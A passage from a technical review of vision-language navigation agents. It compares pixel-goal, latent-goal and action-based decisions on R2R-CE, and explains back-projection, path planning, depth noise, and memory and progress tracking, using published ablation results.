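| StreamVLN | primitive actions | one colour camera | 7 billion | about 26.3 million | 56.9% |
| NaVILA | verbal commands | one colour camera | 8 billion | 13.1 million | 54.0% |
| ETPNav | waypoint choice | full-circle colour and depth, position | not listed | not listed | 57.0% |
| DualVLN | pixel and latent goals | one colour camera | 7 billion plus motion module | about 12 million | 64.3% |
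| NavForesee | latent goal | full-circle colour | 3 billion | about 1.5 million before balancing | 66.2% |
| GroundingVLN | pixel goal | three colour views, depth for motion | 4 billion | 188,000 | 69.9% |

The advantage of pixel goals in this table may partly reflect differences in training. StreamVLN scored 45.6% when it trained only on the R2R and RxR data, and extra data added 11.3 points without changing the form of its decisions. That gain is larger than the 7.4-point gap between StreamVLN and DualVLN. The gap between the two waypoint agents is larger still. SmartWay, which has no navigation training, succeeded in 29.0% of runs, 28 points below ETPNav.

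### Comparisons that hold more fixed

An early study, *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021), found no clear best choice among related models that ranged from low-level actions to freely placed waypoints. The more flexible models produced simpler paths that a real robot could complete faster, but low-level actions could score better at navigation because they followed shortest paths more closely.

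In the most useful recent comparison, Bao and colleagues trained one model on the same data with the same image history and changed only what it wrote. The RxR-CE results cover the American English instructions.

| What the model writes | R2R-CE success | Calls per run on R2R-CE | RxR-CE success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 32.9% | 46.6 | 23.3% |
| Four actions | 37.0% | 15.8 | 28.3% |
| An action, plus a pixel if it is "forward" | 2.8% | 4.8 | 8.5% |
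| An action, then a pixel in a second call | 43.7% | 16.9 | 30.1% |
| A pixel only | 54.1% | 7.8 | 43.8% |

The 21.2-point advantage of pixels over single actions on R2R-CE comes from both the output format and how far the agent walks per decision. When the pixel agent could take only one step per decision, it succeeded in 36.1% of runs, just 3.2 points more than the single-action agent. With two steps per decision, it made about as many calls as the four-action agent and did 5.4 points better. Most of the 21.2-point gain appeared only when the agent could walk further on each decision, which a pixel goal allows because it gives the motion module a place to keep heading for.

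The pixel agent also used a depth sensor and a planner that turned points into movements, neither of which the action agents needed. Both are part of using pixel output, so including them is reasonable when comparing complete systems. But because of them, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of changing the model's output alone.

The agent that scored 2.8% could express nearly the same decisions as the one that wrote only pixels, yet it almost always failed. Bao and colleagues suspect that training suffered because a forward move required a word and two coordinates, while a turn or stop required only one word. A form may therefore perform poorly because of how the builder formatted it.

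The two-call version follows DualVLN's design but scored 43.7%, compared with 60.9% for DualVLN's high-level model with ideal motion. Nearly the same form of decision can therefore lead to results 17 points apart when the model, the training data and the motion module differ.

*CoFL-S* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested only the final step, from a known subtask to movement. At every moment, the test gave each agent the right part of the instruction, based on the agent's position along the reference path. The agents used the same image and language encoder, so they differed mainly in what they predicted and how they learned to predict it.

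One navigation agent predicts a flow field, which gives a direction of travel for every spot on the visible floor. For "go past the sofa", the directions would curve round the open side of the sofa. If the robot drifted half a metre off course, the field would already contain a direction for its new position.

The table gives success rates for five types of output, tested on 1,200 R2R-CE runs in which the agents made a new prediction two, five or ten times a second.

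| Output | 2 per second | 5 per second | 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| Next velocity | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| Sequence of movements | 28% | 29% | 27% |
| Endpoint, with a planner that has the true map | 26% | 27% | 27% |
| Flow field | 37% | 37% | 36% |

Apart from the flow field, the outputs differ by no more than 4 points at five or ten predictions per second. At two per second, the agents that predict only the next action or velocity fall behind, as expected if a longer plan helps while the robot waits for new instructions. Predicting an endpoint doesn't guarantee success, even when the planner has the true map. Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest that the planner's shortest paths run close to walls, where the camera has a poor view of landmarks.

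The flow field's advantage may come from its training as well as its form. Each training image supplies the correct direction at many places on the floor, whereas the other agents learn from one action, path or endpoint. Adding a flow field to StreamVLN, already a strong agent, and training it further mainly improved movement around obstacles. The share of control steps in which something blocked the robot fell from 7% to 2%, while success rose only from 57% to 58%.

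In a controlled test in *LCLA* (2026), replacing direct actions with latent goals raised success from 60.1% to 90.4% in one room and from 49.3% to 80.5% in another, using the same language-guided perception. With simpler perception, latent goals also beat direct actions, by 13.5 points in the first room and 38.2 in the second. However, the latent-goal agent passed its predicted features to an action network that had already been trained and then frozen, so the gain includes the benefit of that earlier training. Two rooms are also a much narrower test than R2R-CE.

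### What NavForesee and SEDualVLN add

*NavForesee* and *SEDualVLN* both help explain what a decision needs, though neither compares decision forms in a controlled test. NavForesee learns to summarise the completed part of the instruction, plan the next part in words, and predict visual features of the near future and the next milestone. Liu, Xie and colleagues removed these tasks but kept the same waypoint output. The last column gives the stopping gap.

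| What remains | Success | Oracle success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and both predictions | 66.2% | 78.4% | 12.2 |
| Planning and near prediction | 58.6% | 76.4% | 17.8 |
| Both predictions | 48.8% | 75.5% | 26.7 |
| Near prediction only | 47.8% | 75.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 52.6% | 67.4% | 14.8 |

Removing planning lowered success by 17.4 points but oracle success by only 2.9 points. The agent still came close to the goal, but it was much worse at stopping there. A latent goal can therefore lead a robot through the right rooms even if it represents poorly whether the robot has finished the instruction.

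Liu, Xie and colleagues write that navigation worsened most when they removed all three tasks. Their table supports this for oracle success but not for success. The version with none of the tasks had a higher success rate than both versions that predicted the future without planning. Prediction brought those agents near the goal more often, but without planning, they too often failed to stop there.

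*SEDualVLN* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of decision in one agent. A fast model, trained on navigation, outputs primitive actions, while GPT-4o chooses a frontier, a place where the explored and unexplored parts of the map meet. The system plans a path to each frontier and renders the views along it, and GPT-4o picks the path whose views best match the instruction.

| Decisions used | R2R-CE success | Time per run |
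|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions only | 62.8% | 48.9 s |
| Frontier choice only | 59.8% | 294.3 s |
| Both | 67.3% | 57.3 s |

The 3-point difference between the separate systems isn't evidence that primitive actions work better, because one system uses a model trained for navigation and the other uses a general-purpose model. Builders can learn more from the combined system, in which small movements keep the robot going while the slower model compares whole routes. This raises success by 4.5 points and adds only 8.4 seconds to an average run.

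## Turning a point in the image into a path

A pixel goal contains neither the distance to the chosen patch of floor nor a way round whatever stands in between, so the motion module has to work out both. The traditional method has six steps:

1. Read the depth at the pixel.
2. Back-project the pixel, which means calculating where that patch of floor is relative to the camera.
3. Place the result on a map, using the robot's own position and heading.
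4. Check that the robot can stand there.
5. Search the map for a path, usually with an algorithm called A*.
6. Follow the path.

GroundingVLN works roughly this way, with no learned component after the high-level model. DualVLN instead uses a trained network to produce a path directly from the goal and the camera images.

### Back-projection

Each pixel corresponds to a ray leaving the camera, and the depth reading shows where along that ray the surface lies. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LaViRA*, write the calculation as

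(X, Y, Z)ᵀ = d · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)ᵀ

where u and v are the pixel's column and row, and d is the depth in metres, measured straight ahead and not along the slanting ray. K is the camera's intrinsic matrix. It holds the position of the image centre (u₀, v₀) and the focal length f in pixels. X, Y and Z are the distances to the right of the camera, below it and in front of it. For a camera with square pixels, the formula comes down to

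X = d(u − u₀)/f, Y = d(v − v₀)/f, Z = d

GroundingVLN's simulated front camera has a focal length of 277 pixels, so an object 1 metre wide and 1 metre away spans 277 pixels. Suppose such a camera is level and 1.2 metres above the floor. The high-level model picks a pixel 50 columns right of the centre and 111 rows below it, where the depth is 3 metres. The point is then 3 metres ahead, 0.54 metres to the right and 1.20 metres down, which puts it on the floor. If the depth were 2.5 metres instead, the point would be only 1 metre down, on top of something 20 centimetres high.

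The next formula places the point on the map. With the map's axes labelled east (E) and north (N), and the robot at (Eᵣ, Nᵣ) with heading θ measured anticlockwise from east, it is

E = Eᵣ + Z cos θ + X sin θ

N = Nᵣ + Z sin θ − X cos θ

If the robot is 4 metres east and 2 metres north of the map's origin and faces north (θ = 90°), the example point is 4.54 metres east and 5 metres north of the origin. This calculation assumes a level camera. Li and colleagues tilt the camera on their real robot down by 30 degrees, which requires one more rotation first.

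Any error in the robot's estimate of its own heading also moves the goal. If the estimate is wrong by 5 degrees, a point 3 metres away shifts sideways by 0.26 metres and a point 8 metres away by 0.70 metres. GroundingVLN estimates its position and heading with RTAB-Map, an open-source program that builds a map from colour and depth images while locating the camera in it.

### Finding a path and following it

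As GroundingVLN moves, it collects depth points into a map of walkable ground, obstacles and changes of height, including stairs. A planner also has to allow for the robot's width, usually by treating all floor within one body radius of an obstacle as blocked. With a radius of 0.25 metres, a doorway 0.8 metres wide leaves a strip only 0.3 metres wide for the robot's centre.

When Bao and colleagues compared about 104,000 of their agent's pixel goals with the correct ones, they found that 7.49% of the agent's goals were in places where it could not walk. A planner can move such a goal to the nearest free floor or request another from the high-level model. Moving the goal is usually harmless if it is beside a sofa, but if it is on a thin wall, the nearest free floor may be in the next room.

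A* then divides the map into cells and gives each cell n the score

g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best path found so far from the robot to the cell, and h(n) is the straight-line distance from the cell to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score and examines its neighbours, until it reaches the goal. If the sofa blocks the direct line, the search runs into it, the scores of the cells in front of it stop improving, and the cells at either end become the better bet. The straight-line distance never overestimates the rest of the route, so the path that A* returns is the shortest one on the grid.

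Shortest paths tend to graze corners. *NavDP* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in the example paths it generates in simulation. It runs A* on a grid with 0.2-metre cells, shifts each point on the path to a nearby spot further from obstacles, and joins the points with a smooth curve.

In Habitat, the follower can turn only in steps of 15 degrees. The example goal is about 10 degrees to the right, so the agent can't face it exactly. If it turns once and walks 3 metres, it misses by about 25 centimetres unless the follower corrects its aim on the way.

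A real robot can steer continuously, and *DA-Nav* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple controller to do this for robots that walk through cities. A high-level model predicts six points covering the next three seconds. The controller turns the robot towards the farthest point, at a rate proportional to the angle between that point and the robot's heading, and slows down for sharp turns. Ignoring the five nearer points makes the motion less jerky when the predictions are noisy or late. But the controller doesn't search for a way round obstacles, and aiming at the farthest point can make the robot cut a corner. These limitations matter less on an open pavement than in a room full of furniture.

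### How a few pixels become metres

On a flat floor, a level camera at height h sees a point at distance D below the horizon by p pixels, where

D = f · h / p

With f = 277 and h = 1.2 metres, a goal 3 metres away is 111 pixels below the horizon, and one 8 metres away is 42 pixels below. The table shows the effect of a 10-pixel error by the high-level model.

| Direction of the error | Goal at 3 m | Goal at 8 m |
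|---|---|---|
| Towards the horizon | lands at 3.3 m | lands at 10.5 m |
| Away from the horizon | lands at 2.8 m | lands at 6.4 m |
| Sideways | 0.11 m to one side | 0.29 m to one side |

If the model picks a point on the floor that is slightly off, the distance error is roughly D²/(f · h) per pixel, where D is the distance to the point, f is the focal length in pixels and h is the camera's height. Doubling the distance quadruples this error and doubles the sideways error. A perfect depth sensor doesn't help, because it correctly measures the distance to the wrong patch of floor.

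Bao and colleagues' measurements look much like this. Their agent's goals were off by an average of 37.8 pixels, or 1.20 metres and 9.03 degrees after back-projection. For a goal 3 metres away, 9 degrees amounts to about half a metre sideways, so most of a 1.20-metre error would be in the goal's distance rather than its direction. Some of this error may be harmless, because the correct answer was always the farthest visible point on the route, and a nearer point on the same route counted as an error.

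An agent that chooses a new goal before reaching the current one can also correct a misjudged distance, because the same pixel error produces a smaller position error from close up. This may partly explain why Bao and colleagues' agent did worse when it walked all the way to each goal.

Errors at the edges of objects are less predictable. An error of a few pixels can move the goal from the floor to the arm of the sofa, or from the top of the sofa to a wall several metres behind it. LaViRA reduces the risk by having a general-purpose model draw a box round a target object. It then uses the pixel at the bottom centre of the box, where the object usually meets the floor. Ding and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, running the same 100 R2R-CE instructions three times for each.

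| How LaViRA gets the position | Success | Oracle success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom centre of the box | 36.0% | 43.3% | 28.3 |
| Median depth in the box | 34.0% | 51.0% | 21.8 |
| A point the model names directly | 31.0% | 45.3% | 19.4 |

The differences in success are not much larger than the variation between repeats, which was 5.6 points for the directly named point. The difference in SPL is more convincing. With the alternatives, the agent came near the destination at least as often, but it took longer routes and more often ended up somewhere else.

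### Noisy depth

Many robots measure depth with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in clearly different places in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The shift in pixels is f · B / Z, where B is the distance between the lenses and Z the depth. When the shift is small, a tiny error in measuring it makes a big difference to the depth. The typical depth error is about

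σ_Z ≈ Z² · σ / (f · B)

where σ is the typical error in the shift.

Li and colleagues used this formula to imitate the Intel RealSense D435, a common stereo camera. They set B to 5 centimetres and σ to 0.08 pixels, which gives a typical error of about 0.6 centimetres at 1 metre, 5 centimetres at 3 metres and 14 centimetres at 5 metres. They then reran GroundingVLN on R2R-CE.

| Depth | Success | Oracle success | SPL | Navigation error |
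|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 69.9% | 74.8% | 64.1 | 3.66 m |
| Noisy | 65.5% | 71.2% | 59.7 | 4.14 m |

The agent's success rate fell by 4.4 points, mostly because it came within 3 metres of the destination less often. That loss is surprisingly large, since moving a goal by 5 centimetres should hardly matter when a 10-pixel mistake can move it by 30 centimetres and the agent may stop anywhere within 3 metres of the destination.

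But GroundingVLN also uses depth to build its map and estimate its position. Noise in the depth readings could put false obstacles in a doorway or cause errors in the agent's heading estimate to build up, and either could hurt navigation more than a slightly misplaced goal. Li and colleagues didn't separate these effects. A tester could separate them by adding noise only to the depth reading at the goal pixel and keeping the map and position estimate exact.

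The test is also milder than conditions in a real building. It adds small random errors to existing readings but doesn't reproduce the gaps that a real sensor leaves at windows and shiny surfaces.

### No depth at all

Windows in Habitat can lack depth values. Ding and colleagues list this among the common causes of LaViRA's failures because it put goals in the wrong place. Software often stores a missing reading as zero, as Li and colleagues did in their noise test for depths outside 0.17 to 5 metres. If the planner uses that zero as a distance, back-projection gives X = Y = Z = 0, which places the goal at the camera's position.

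One remedy is to estimate the missing depth from neighbouring pixels. Bao and colleagues did this on a real robot that measured depth with LiDAR, a laser scanner whose readings are too sparse to cover every pixel. They name inaccuracy in the interpolated depth as one of the two main causes of the robot's failures. For example, halfway between the arm of a sofa at 2 metres and a wall at 6 metres, interpolation would give 4 metres, where there is nothing.

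When its depth readings become unreliable, DA-Nav assumes that the ground is flat and calculates the distance from the pixel's position alone, as in the formula for D above. This needs no depth sensor, but it gives wrong distances on stairs and slopes, and it is sensitive to the angle of the camera. If a walking robot's body tips by 1 degree, the horizon moves by about 5 pixels, and unless the software corrects for the tilt, it can place a goal 8 metres away at 9 metres.

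This method also fails with glass doors. The agent can see the floor on the other side, and the formula gives a reasonable position for it, but the calculation doesn't detect the door in between. If the map has no depth for the glass either, A* may plan a path straight through it. Ding and colleagues suggest adding LiDAR or combining it with stereo depth. LiDAR alone may not be enough, since laser light also passes through clear glass.

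### Planners that learn to produce the path

A map-based planner passes information through several stages. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *iPlanner* that each stage adds delay and can magnify errors from the previous one. For example, if a filter removes a thin table leg as noise, the leg is missing from the map and the planned path can run through it.

Their planner, iPlanner, replaces the stages with one network. It takes a single depth image and the position of the goal, predicts a few key points, and joins them with a smooth curve. It also estimates the probability of a collision, and the robot follows the path only if that probability is below one half. iPlanner plans about four times as fast as the classic method they compared it with.

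iPlanner learns without example paths. During training, Yang and colleagues lay each predicted path over a map of the training building and calculate a cost, which rises if the path runs close to obstacles, ends far from the goal or moves unevenly. They then adjust the network to lower the cost. In use, it needs no map.

NavDP learns from examples, namely Cai and colleagues' 56,000 simulated paths. It takes a colour image, a depth image and a goal, and generates several candidate paths by starting from random ones and gradually refining them. A second part of the network, the critic, scores each candidate for safety. The critic learned to predict the value

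V = −(number of points within 0.5 m of an obstacle) + 0.1 × (clearance at the end − clearance at the start)

where clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The critic doesn't receive the goal, so it can't prefer a path for getting closer. NavDP also cuts off all depth readings at 3 metres to reduce the difference between simulated and real sensors, which means that a wall at 4 metres and one at 8 look equally far away.

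DualVLN's own learned motion module, which Wei and colleagues call System 1, uses no depth. iPlanner and NavDP are the two existing planners that they tried in its place, giving them positions back-projected from DualVLN's pixel goals with exact depth. The fuller results for unseen buildings were:

| Motion module | Success | Oracle success | Gap | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPlanner | 47.1% | 55.5% | 8.5 | 41.1 |
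| NavDP | 58.7% | 67.3% | 8.6 | 51.0 |
| System 1 | 63.6% | 69.9% | 6.3 | 56.5 |

Wei and colleagues give two reasons for System 1's lead. One is that the other planners take unfamiliar paths, which lead the high-level model to choose worse pixel goals. The gap column offers some support for this. NavDP brought the agent near the destination almost as often as System 1 did, and nearly half of its 4.9-point deficit arose because the agent didn't stop there. The high-level model decides when to stop, so changing the planner could affect stopping only through what the camera sees.

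Their other reason is that System 1 tolerates small errors in the pixel goal. If the high-level model marks the arm of the sofa instead of the floor beside it, the sofa still appears in System 1's images. System 1 learned from paths that go around furniture, so its path tends to pass beside the sofa toward the mark. Wei and colleagues support this with example images but don't report how often it happens.

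This tolerance doesn't extend to semantic errors. If the high-level model miscounts and marks the floor in front of the third door instead of the second, the floor is still clear and the path safe, so nothing in the images conflicts with the mark. The latent goal is unlikely to correct the mistake either, because its features come from the same model.

### Is iPlanner simply the weaker planner?

In *OccPlanner*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that iPlanner did better than NavDP when the goals were exact, the opposite of what the earlier comparison might suggest. They tested both in 60 simulated homes, shops and cluttered rooms, counting a run as a success if the robot stopped within 0.5 metres of the goal. iPlanner's advantage held in every type of scene and at both distance ranges.

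The table averages the paper's results over the four scene types. It includes the paper's own planner, OccPlanner, which receives a pixel and learns to estimate the goal's position and the layout of nearby obstacles from eight recent colour and depth images.

| Planner | Form of the goal | Goals 3–5 m away | Goals 5–8 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPlanner | exact position | 81.8% | 73.5% |
| NavDP | exact position | 71.8% | 64.4% |
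| OccPlanner | pixel | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| NavDP | pixel | 18.3% | 14.2% |

iPlanner leads by about 10 points when the goals are exact and trails by almost 12 when they come from DualVLN's high-level model. The two tests used different buildings and success thresholds, so goal quality may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is a good reason to test a planner with goals from the high-level model it will work with, rather than choose it by its score on exact goals.

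The collapse in NavDP's performance when it receives a pixel shows how important back-projection is. Huang and colleagues used an option in NavDP's published code for which Cai and colleagues had reported no separate results, so a better-trained version's performance might not drop as much. Still, having depth images doesn't ensure that a network learns to turn pixels into positions.

OccPlanner scores close to iPlanner without receiving the goal's position, but the experiment omits the obvious comparison with iPlanner using a position back-projected from the goal pixel. The simulator always supplied the correct pixel in this test. With accurate depth, back-projection would have given iPlanner nearly the exact position while the goal was in view, so iPlanner would probably have scored about as well as it did in the table.

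Huang and colleagues argue that back-projection becomes unreliable when something hides the goal or the sensor is noisy. If a chair comes between the robot and its goal, the depth measured at the goal's pixel is the chair's depth. A system can avoid this by calculating the goal's position once, while the goal is visible, and storing it on the map, but it then depends on the robot's estimate of its own movement.

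A map also helps with obstacles the camera has already passed. Huang and colleagues tested OccPlanner on a four-legged robot, and even after further training on real images, the robot touched something in 5 of 20 trials. Most of these contacts happened when the camera on the robot's head had passed an obstacle but its body or legs had not. OccPlanner keeps no lasting record of obstacles, so it no longer accounted for them. A map would still have included them, although it might also have included a person who had since walked away.

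## Keeping track of place and progress on a long route

The high-level model, like the motion module, has to account for things the camera has already passed. By the time the agent reaches the second door, the first may be behind it. The agent completes "pass the sofa" at about the moment the sofa leaves the picture, and from then on the image shows no sofa, just as it did before the sofa came into view.

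An agent can read the current image correctly and still not know how far along the route it is. Suppose it is told to stop at the second door in a corridor where all the doors look alike, and it decides using only the current image and the instruction. It then has the same probability p of stopping at each door, so its chance of passing the first door and stopping at the second is p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

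The agent therefore has to remember its place (where it is in relation to what it has seen) and its progress (which parts of the instruction it has completed). Mistakes about either lead to five typical failures.

| Failure | The agent's mistake | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a subtask | treats a finished part as unfinished | turns back to look for a sofa it has passed |
| Skipping a subtask | treats an unfinished part as finished | counts doors before it has reached the sofa |
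| Circling | doesn't recognise a place it has visited | walks round the sofa and back to the kitchen |
| Stopping early | believes it has finished | stops at the first door |
| Stopping late | misses the moment it finishes | walks on to the third door |

### When a wrong turn looks like progress

Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Verify then Steer*, studied 100 failed R2R-CE runs by NaVIDA, an agent built on a VLM. They measured how much attention the model paid to each part of the instruction just before it acted. If the instruction has K parts and part j receives a share pⱼ of that attention, the model's position in the instruction is

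μ = Σ pⱼ · (j − 1)/(K − 1)

This pointer is 0 when all the attention is on the first part and 1 when it is all on the last.

When the pointer was at 0.95 or above, successful runs had covered an average of 79.7% of the initial distance to the goal, while failed runs had covered only 18.4%. For an agent that started 10 metres away, that would leave about 2 metres to go in a successful run and 8 metres in a failed one. Some of this difference is inevitable, because failed runs end away from the goal. The more informative finding is that the agents' attention had moved to the end of the instruction even when they were lost.

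In one run, the agent went the wrong way because "tan couch" was ambiguous. It took the similar rooms it saw next as evidence that it had gone through the dining room. It then acted on the last part of the instruction, "Wait outside the house", and stopped indoors.

To test whether the off-route images caused such errors, Hou and colleagues replaced some of them with plain grey ones. The pointer moved back towards the start in over 91% of the tests. Replacing images from the correct route would be a useful control, since that might move the pointer back just as often.

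They also deleted some or all of the agent's image history at the moment it wrongly stopped. Deleting the earliest 40% made the agent move on in 60% of cases, although the pointer shifted by only 0.026 on average. Deleting all of it shifted the pointer by 0.655, and the agent moved on every time. The large effect of the smaller deletion suggests that the stopping decision depends on more than the pointer.

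Deleting history could also undo a correct stop. Hou and colleagues' recovery system therefore first uses a small network to predict from the agent's internal features whether the run has failed. The system deletes images only when the network predicts failure.

An agent can also make the opposite error and fail to recognise that it has completed a stage. *SpaceVLN* (Deng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent sometimes does this in repetitive rooms and corridors, where several doorways fit the same instruction, and walks past the goal.

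### What each kind of memory keeps

Builders have tried several kinds of memory, often in combination.

| Memory | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Past images | the appearance of rooms, doors and objects | explicit positions, so the model has to work out the layout |
| Written summaries | the order of events and selected facts, such as "passed one door" | exact directions and distances, and anything the model left out |
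| Semantic maps | walkable space and named objects, seen from above | most of the appearance, and often height |
| 3D points | measured positions, including height | what the points belong to, unless the system labels them |
| Learned spatial features | cues to the layout in compact form | positions that people or a standard planner can read |

An error in a summary or a map label can persist for the rest of the run, whereas an agent that keeps images can look at them again. But reprocessing images takes time. *JanusVLN* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) timed VGGT, a network that infers three-dimensional layout from ordinary colour images. VGGT reprocessed the whole sequence whenever a new image arrived, which took 0.27 seconds with 8 images and 1.55 seconds with 32.

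### SpaceVLN's map of places

SpaceVLN is a zero-shot agent that divides the work between two general-purpose models. A planner, Qwen3.5-Plus, chooses the next stage of the route, and an executor, the faster Qwen3.5-Flash, chooses the individual movements. One stage runs as follows:

1. The agent turns in a full circle, and the planner receives 12 views along with the spatial memory.
2. The planner rewrites the instruction as a chain of places with landmarks, such as the kitchen and its exit, the living room and its sofa, and the corridor and its second door.
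3. It finds the furthest point in the chain that the views and memory confirm, and makes the next one the target.
4. It gives the executor a direction, a short instruction and a landmark to look for.
5. The executor moves until it arrives, gets blocked or uses up its allowance of steps. The planner then checks progress again.

The system accepts the executor's proposed final stop only if the planner has confirmed every earlier point in the chain and the landmark detector confirms arrival at the last one.

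The memory has two parts. The first is a graph of visited places that records each place's position, floor, room type and landmarks, along with the order of the visits. The system arranges these places around the agent's current position before the planner reads them. The second part is a short list of candidates for the current landmark, with the distance and direction of each. The system clears this list at every new stage.

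Deng and colleagues removed each part of the memory in turn. The results on R2R-CE, with the stopping gap in the last column, were:

| Memory available | Success | Oracle success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and landmarks | 53.3% | 66.8% | 13.5 |
| Places only | 42.9% | 59.0% | 16.1 |
| Landmarks only | 38.9% | 58.6% | 19.7 |
| Neither | 37.3% | 57.4% | 20.1 |

Used alone, the graph of places adds 5.6 points and the landmark list adds 1.6, but together they add 16. One likely reason is that the planner needs the graph to choose the right landmark, while the executor needs the landmark's position to detect when it has arrived. Of the 16 points, 9.4 come from reaching the goal area more often and 6.6 from stopping there more reliably.

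The stage-by-stage arrangement also helps. Removing the planner's structured reasoning lowered success from 44.8% to 39.4% in one comparison and from 42.5% to 38.3% in another. In the first, the average run also grew from 178 steps to 205.

### SparseNav's selective labels

SparseNav, another zero-shot agent, keeps all the geometry it has seen but labels an object only when the instruction makes it relevant. *SparseNav* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that filling the map with irrelevant chairs and lamps wastes computation and may distract the model that reads it.

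The system builds a map of obstacles, free floor and unexplored space from depth images. GPT-5 splits the instruction into parts, tracks which are complete and identifies the landmark that matters now. If that landmark appears to be in view and its position could affect the next move, SAM 3 outlines it. The system uses the depth readings inside the outline to calculate the landmark's position, then stores its label and centre for the rest of the run. GPT-5 chooses the next waypoint from this map, and a standard planner finds a path to it.

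In the running example, the sofa would get a label, but a lamp beside it would appear on the map only as an obstacle.

The table shows R2R-CE success rates with different labelling rules. Without any labels, the agent succeeded in 34.6% of runs.

| Objects labelled | Continuously | When needed |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 36.7% | 38.8% |
| Those relevant to the instruction | 40.2% | 42.8% |

Restricting the labels to relevant objects adds about 4 points, and labelling only when needed adds a little over 2. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that less clutter caused the gain, because selective labelling also changes the evidence available to the model. Detecting every object but drawing only the relevant ones on the map could separate the two effects.

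Label accuracy matters at least as much as selection. With SAM 3's outlines, landmark positions were off by 0.12 metres on average, and the agent succeeded in 42.8% of runs. When the VLM estimated positions without help, the average error was 1.56 metres and success fell to 34.6%, below the 36.5% achieved with no landmark positions. Similarly, in GroundingVLN, inconsistent landmark tags were worse than no tags.

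The way the system draws the map also has a large effect. The 42.8% result used a map centred on the robot, with the robot's heading at the top. When the map stayed centred on the robot but always had north at the top, success fell to 36.2%. With a fixed map of the building, also north-up, it fell to 30.3%. A model reading a fixed map has to convert "left" in the instruction into a direction on the map, and it apparently often gets this wrong.

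On the longer routes of RxR-CE, Chen and colleagues added the parts of the memory one at a time.

| Version | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction, no memory | 29.8% | |
| Adding recent images | 31.5% | 1.7 |
| Splitting the instruction into parts | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| Tracking which parts are complete | 35.0% | 1.8 |
| Adding lasting landmark positions | 40.7% | 5.7 |

Storing landmark locations helped more than splitting the instruction into parts and tracking their completion combined. The order in which these components were added may exaggerate the difference, because the system uses the progress record to decide which landmarks to look for.

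### Memories that the agent learns

JanusVLN stores learned features from colour images and needs no depth sensor. Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder supplies features about what things are, and VGGT supplies features about how they are arranged in space. For each encoder, the system stores the results computed for the first 8 images and the latest 48. When a new image arrives, the encoders use these results instead of processing the old images again.

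JanusVLN succeeded in 52.8% of R2R-CE runs with both its spatial and semantic memories. Success fell to 47.0% without the spatial memory, 45.5% without the semantic memory, and 24.8% without either. These versions used no extra training data, while the fully trained agent reached 60.5%.

The first drop, of 5.8 points, probably reflects more than the loss of memory. The version without spatial memory has exactly the same four scores as a version without VGGT, so Zeng and colleagues apparently removed the whole encoder, including its information about the current image. Replacing VGGT with encoders not trained on 3D layout raised success only to 47.5% and 47.9%, so the 3D training itself helped.

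If that reading is right, the 24.8% version is an ordinary VLM acting only on the current image. Adding just the semantic memory raises its success by 22.2 points, which shows how much an agent loses without a history.

JanusVLN's performance levelled off once it kept the latest 48 images, and its success rate was 52.3% with 64 images. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a fixed-size memory is enough. But a typical R2R-CE route takes about 56 actions, so the images the agent keeps, the first 8 and the latest 48, may cover most of it. On a much longer route, the agent would have to discard images from the middle, and one of them might show the first door.

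*MapDream* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draw a small map from colour images and the instruction. The map has three layers: walkable floor, distance to the goal, and landmarks that the instruction mentions. The simulator provides the correct distances during training. In a new building, the model has to guess where the goal is, so the distance layer is more a prediction than a memory.

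MapDream succeeded in 37.7% of runs without a map and 42.2% with one. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to 45.6%, but it trained the map model and the movement model together, so part of that last gain may come from better movement decisions.

The map doesn't need much detail. With a map 96 pixels wide, the agent had a 42.2% success rate and took 1.3 seconds per decision. With a map four times as wide, the success rate was 43.1%, but each decision took 12.7 seconds. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the map covers only the robot's surroundings and that nothing forces successive maps to agree. A door could therefore move or disappear between two maps, which is a serious weakness for an agent that has to count doors.

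### Estimating progress

An agent can also estimate its progress directly. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used a progress monitor to check that the agent was attending to the right part of the instruction. *Progress-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates progress in words instead of as a number. For example, after the agent passes the sofa, the ideal estimate would be "Leave the kitchen, pass the sofa on your right."

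Standard datasets don't mark which words belong to which part of the route, so Progress-Think learns from two assumptions. The completed part should match the beginning of the instruction, and it should never get shorter as the agent moves. If k̂ᵢ is the estimated length of the completed part at an earlier moment and k̂ⱼ the estimate at a later one, training adds the penalty

max(0, k̂ᵢ − k̂ⱼ)

The second assumption suits a correct route but may suit an agent less well if it has mistaken an armchair for the sofa, because it has to lower its estimate of progress when it sees the real sofa ahead.

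The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often agents that came near the goal also stopped there.

| Progress estimate | Success | Oracle success | Stopped when near |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 44.1% | 75% |
| Percentage complete | 33.4% | 37.7% | 89% |
| Completed part in words | 41.4% | 48.4% | 86% |
| In words, with joint reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 50.4% | 87% |

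When progress was expressed as a percentage, the agent stopped more reliably once it was near the goal but got near it less often. Expressing progress in words improved both. A percentage can indicate that the route is nearly over, but it doesn't identify the next landmark.

The reinforcement learning helped only when Wang and colleagues also penalised progress estimates longer than the whole instruction. Without that penalty, success fell to 40.0%. The final agent, presumably trained on more data than these test versions, succeeded in 60.1% of runs.

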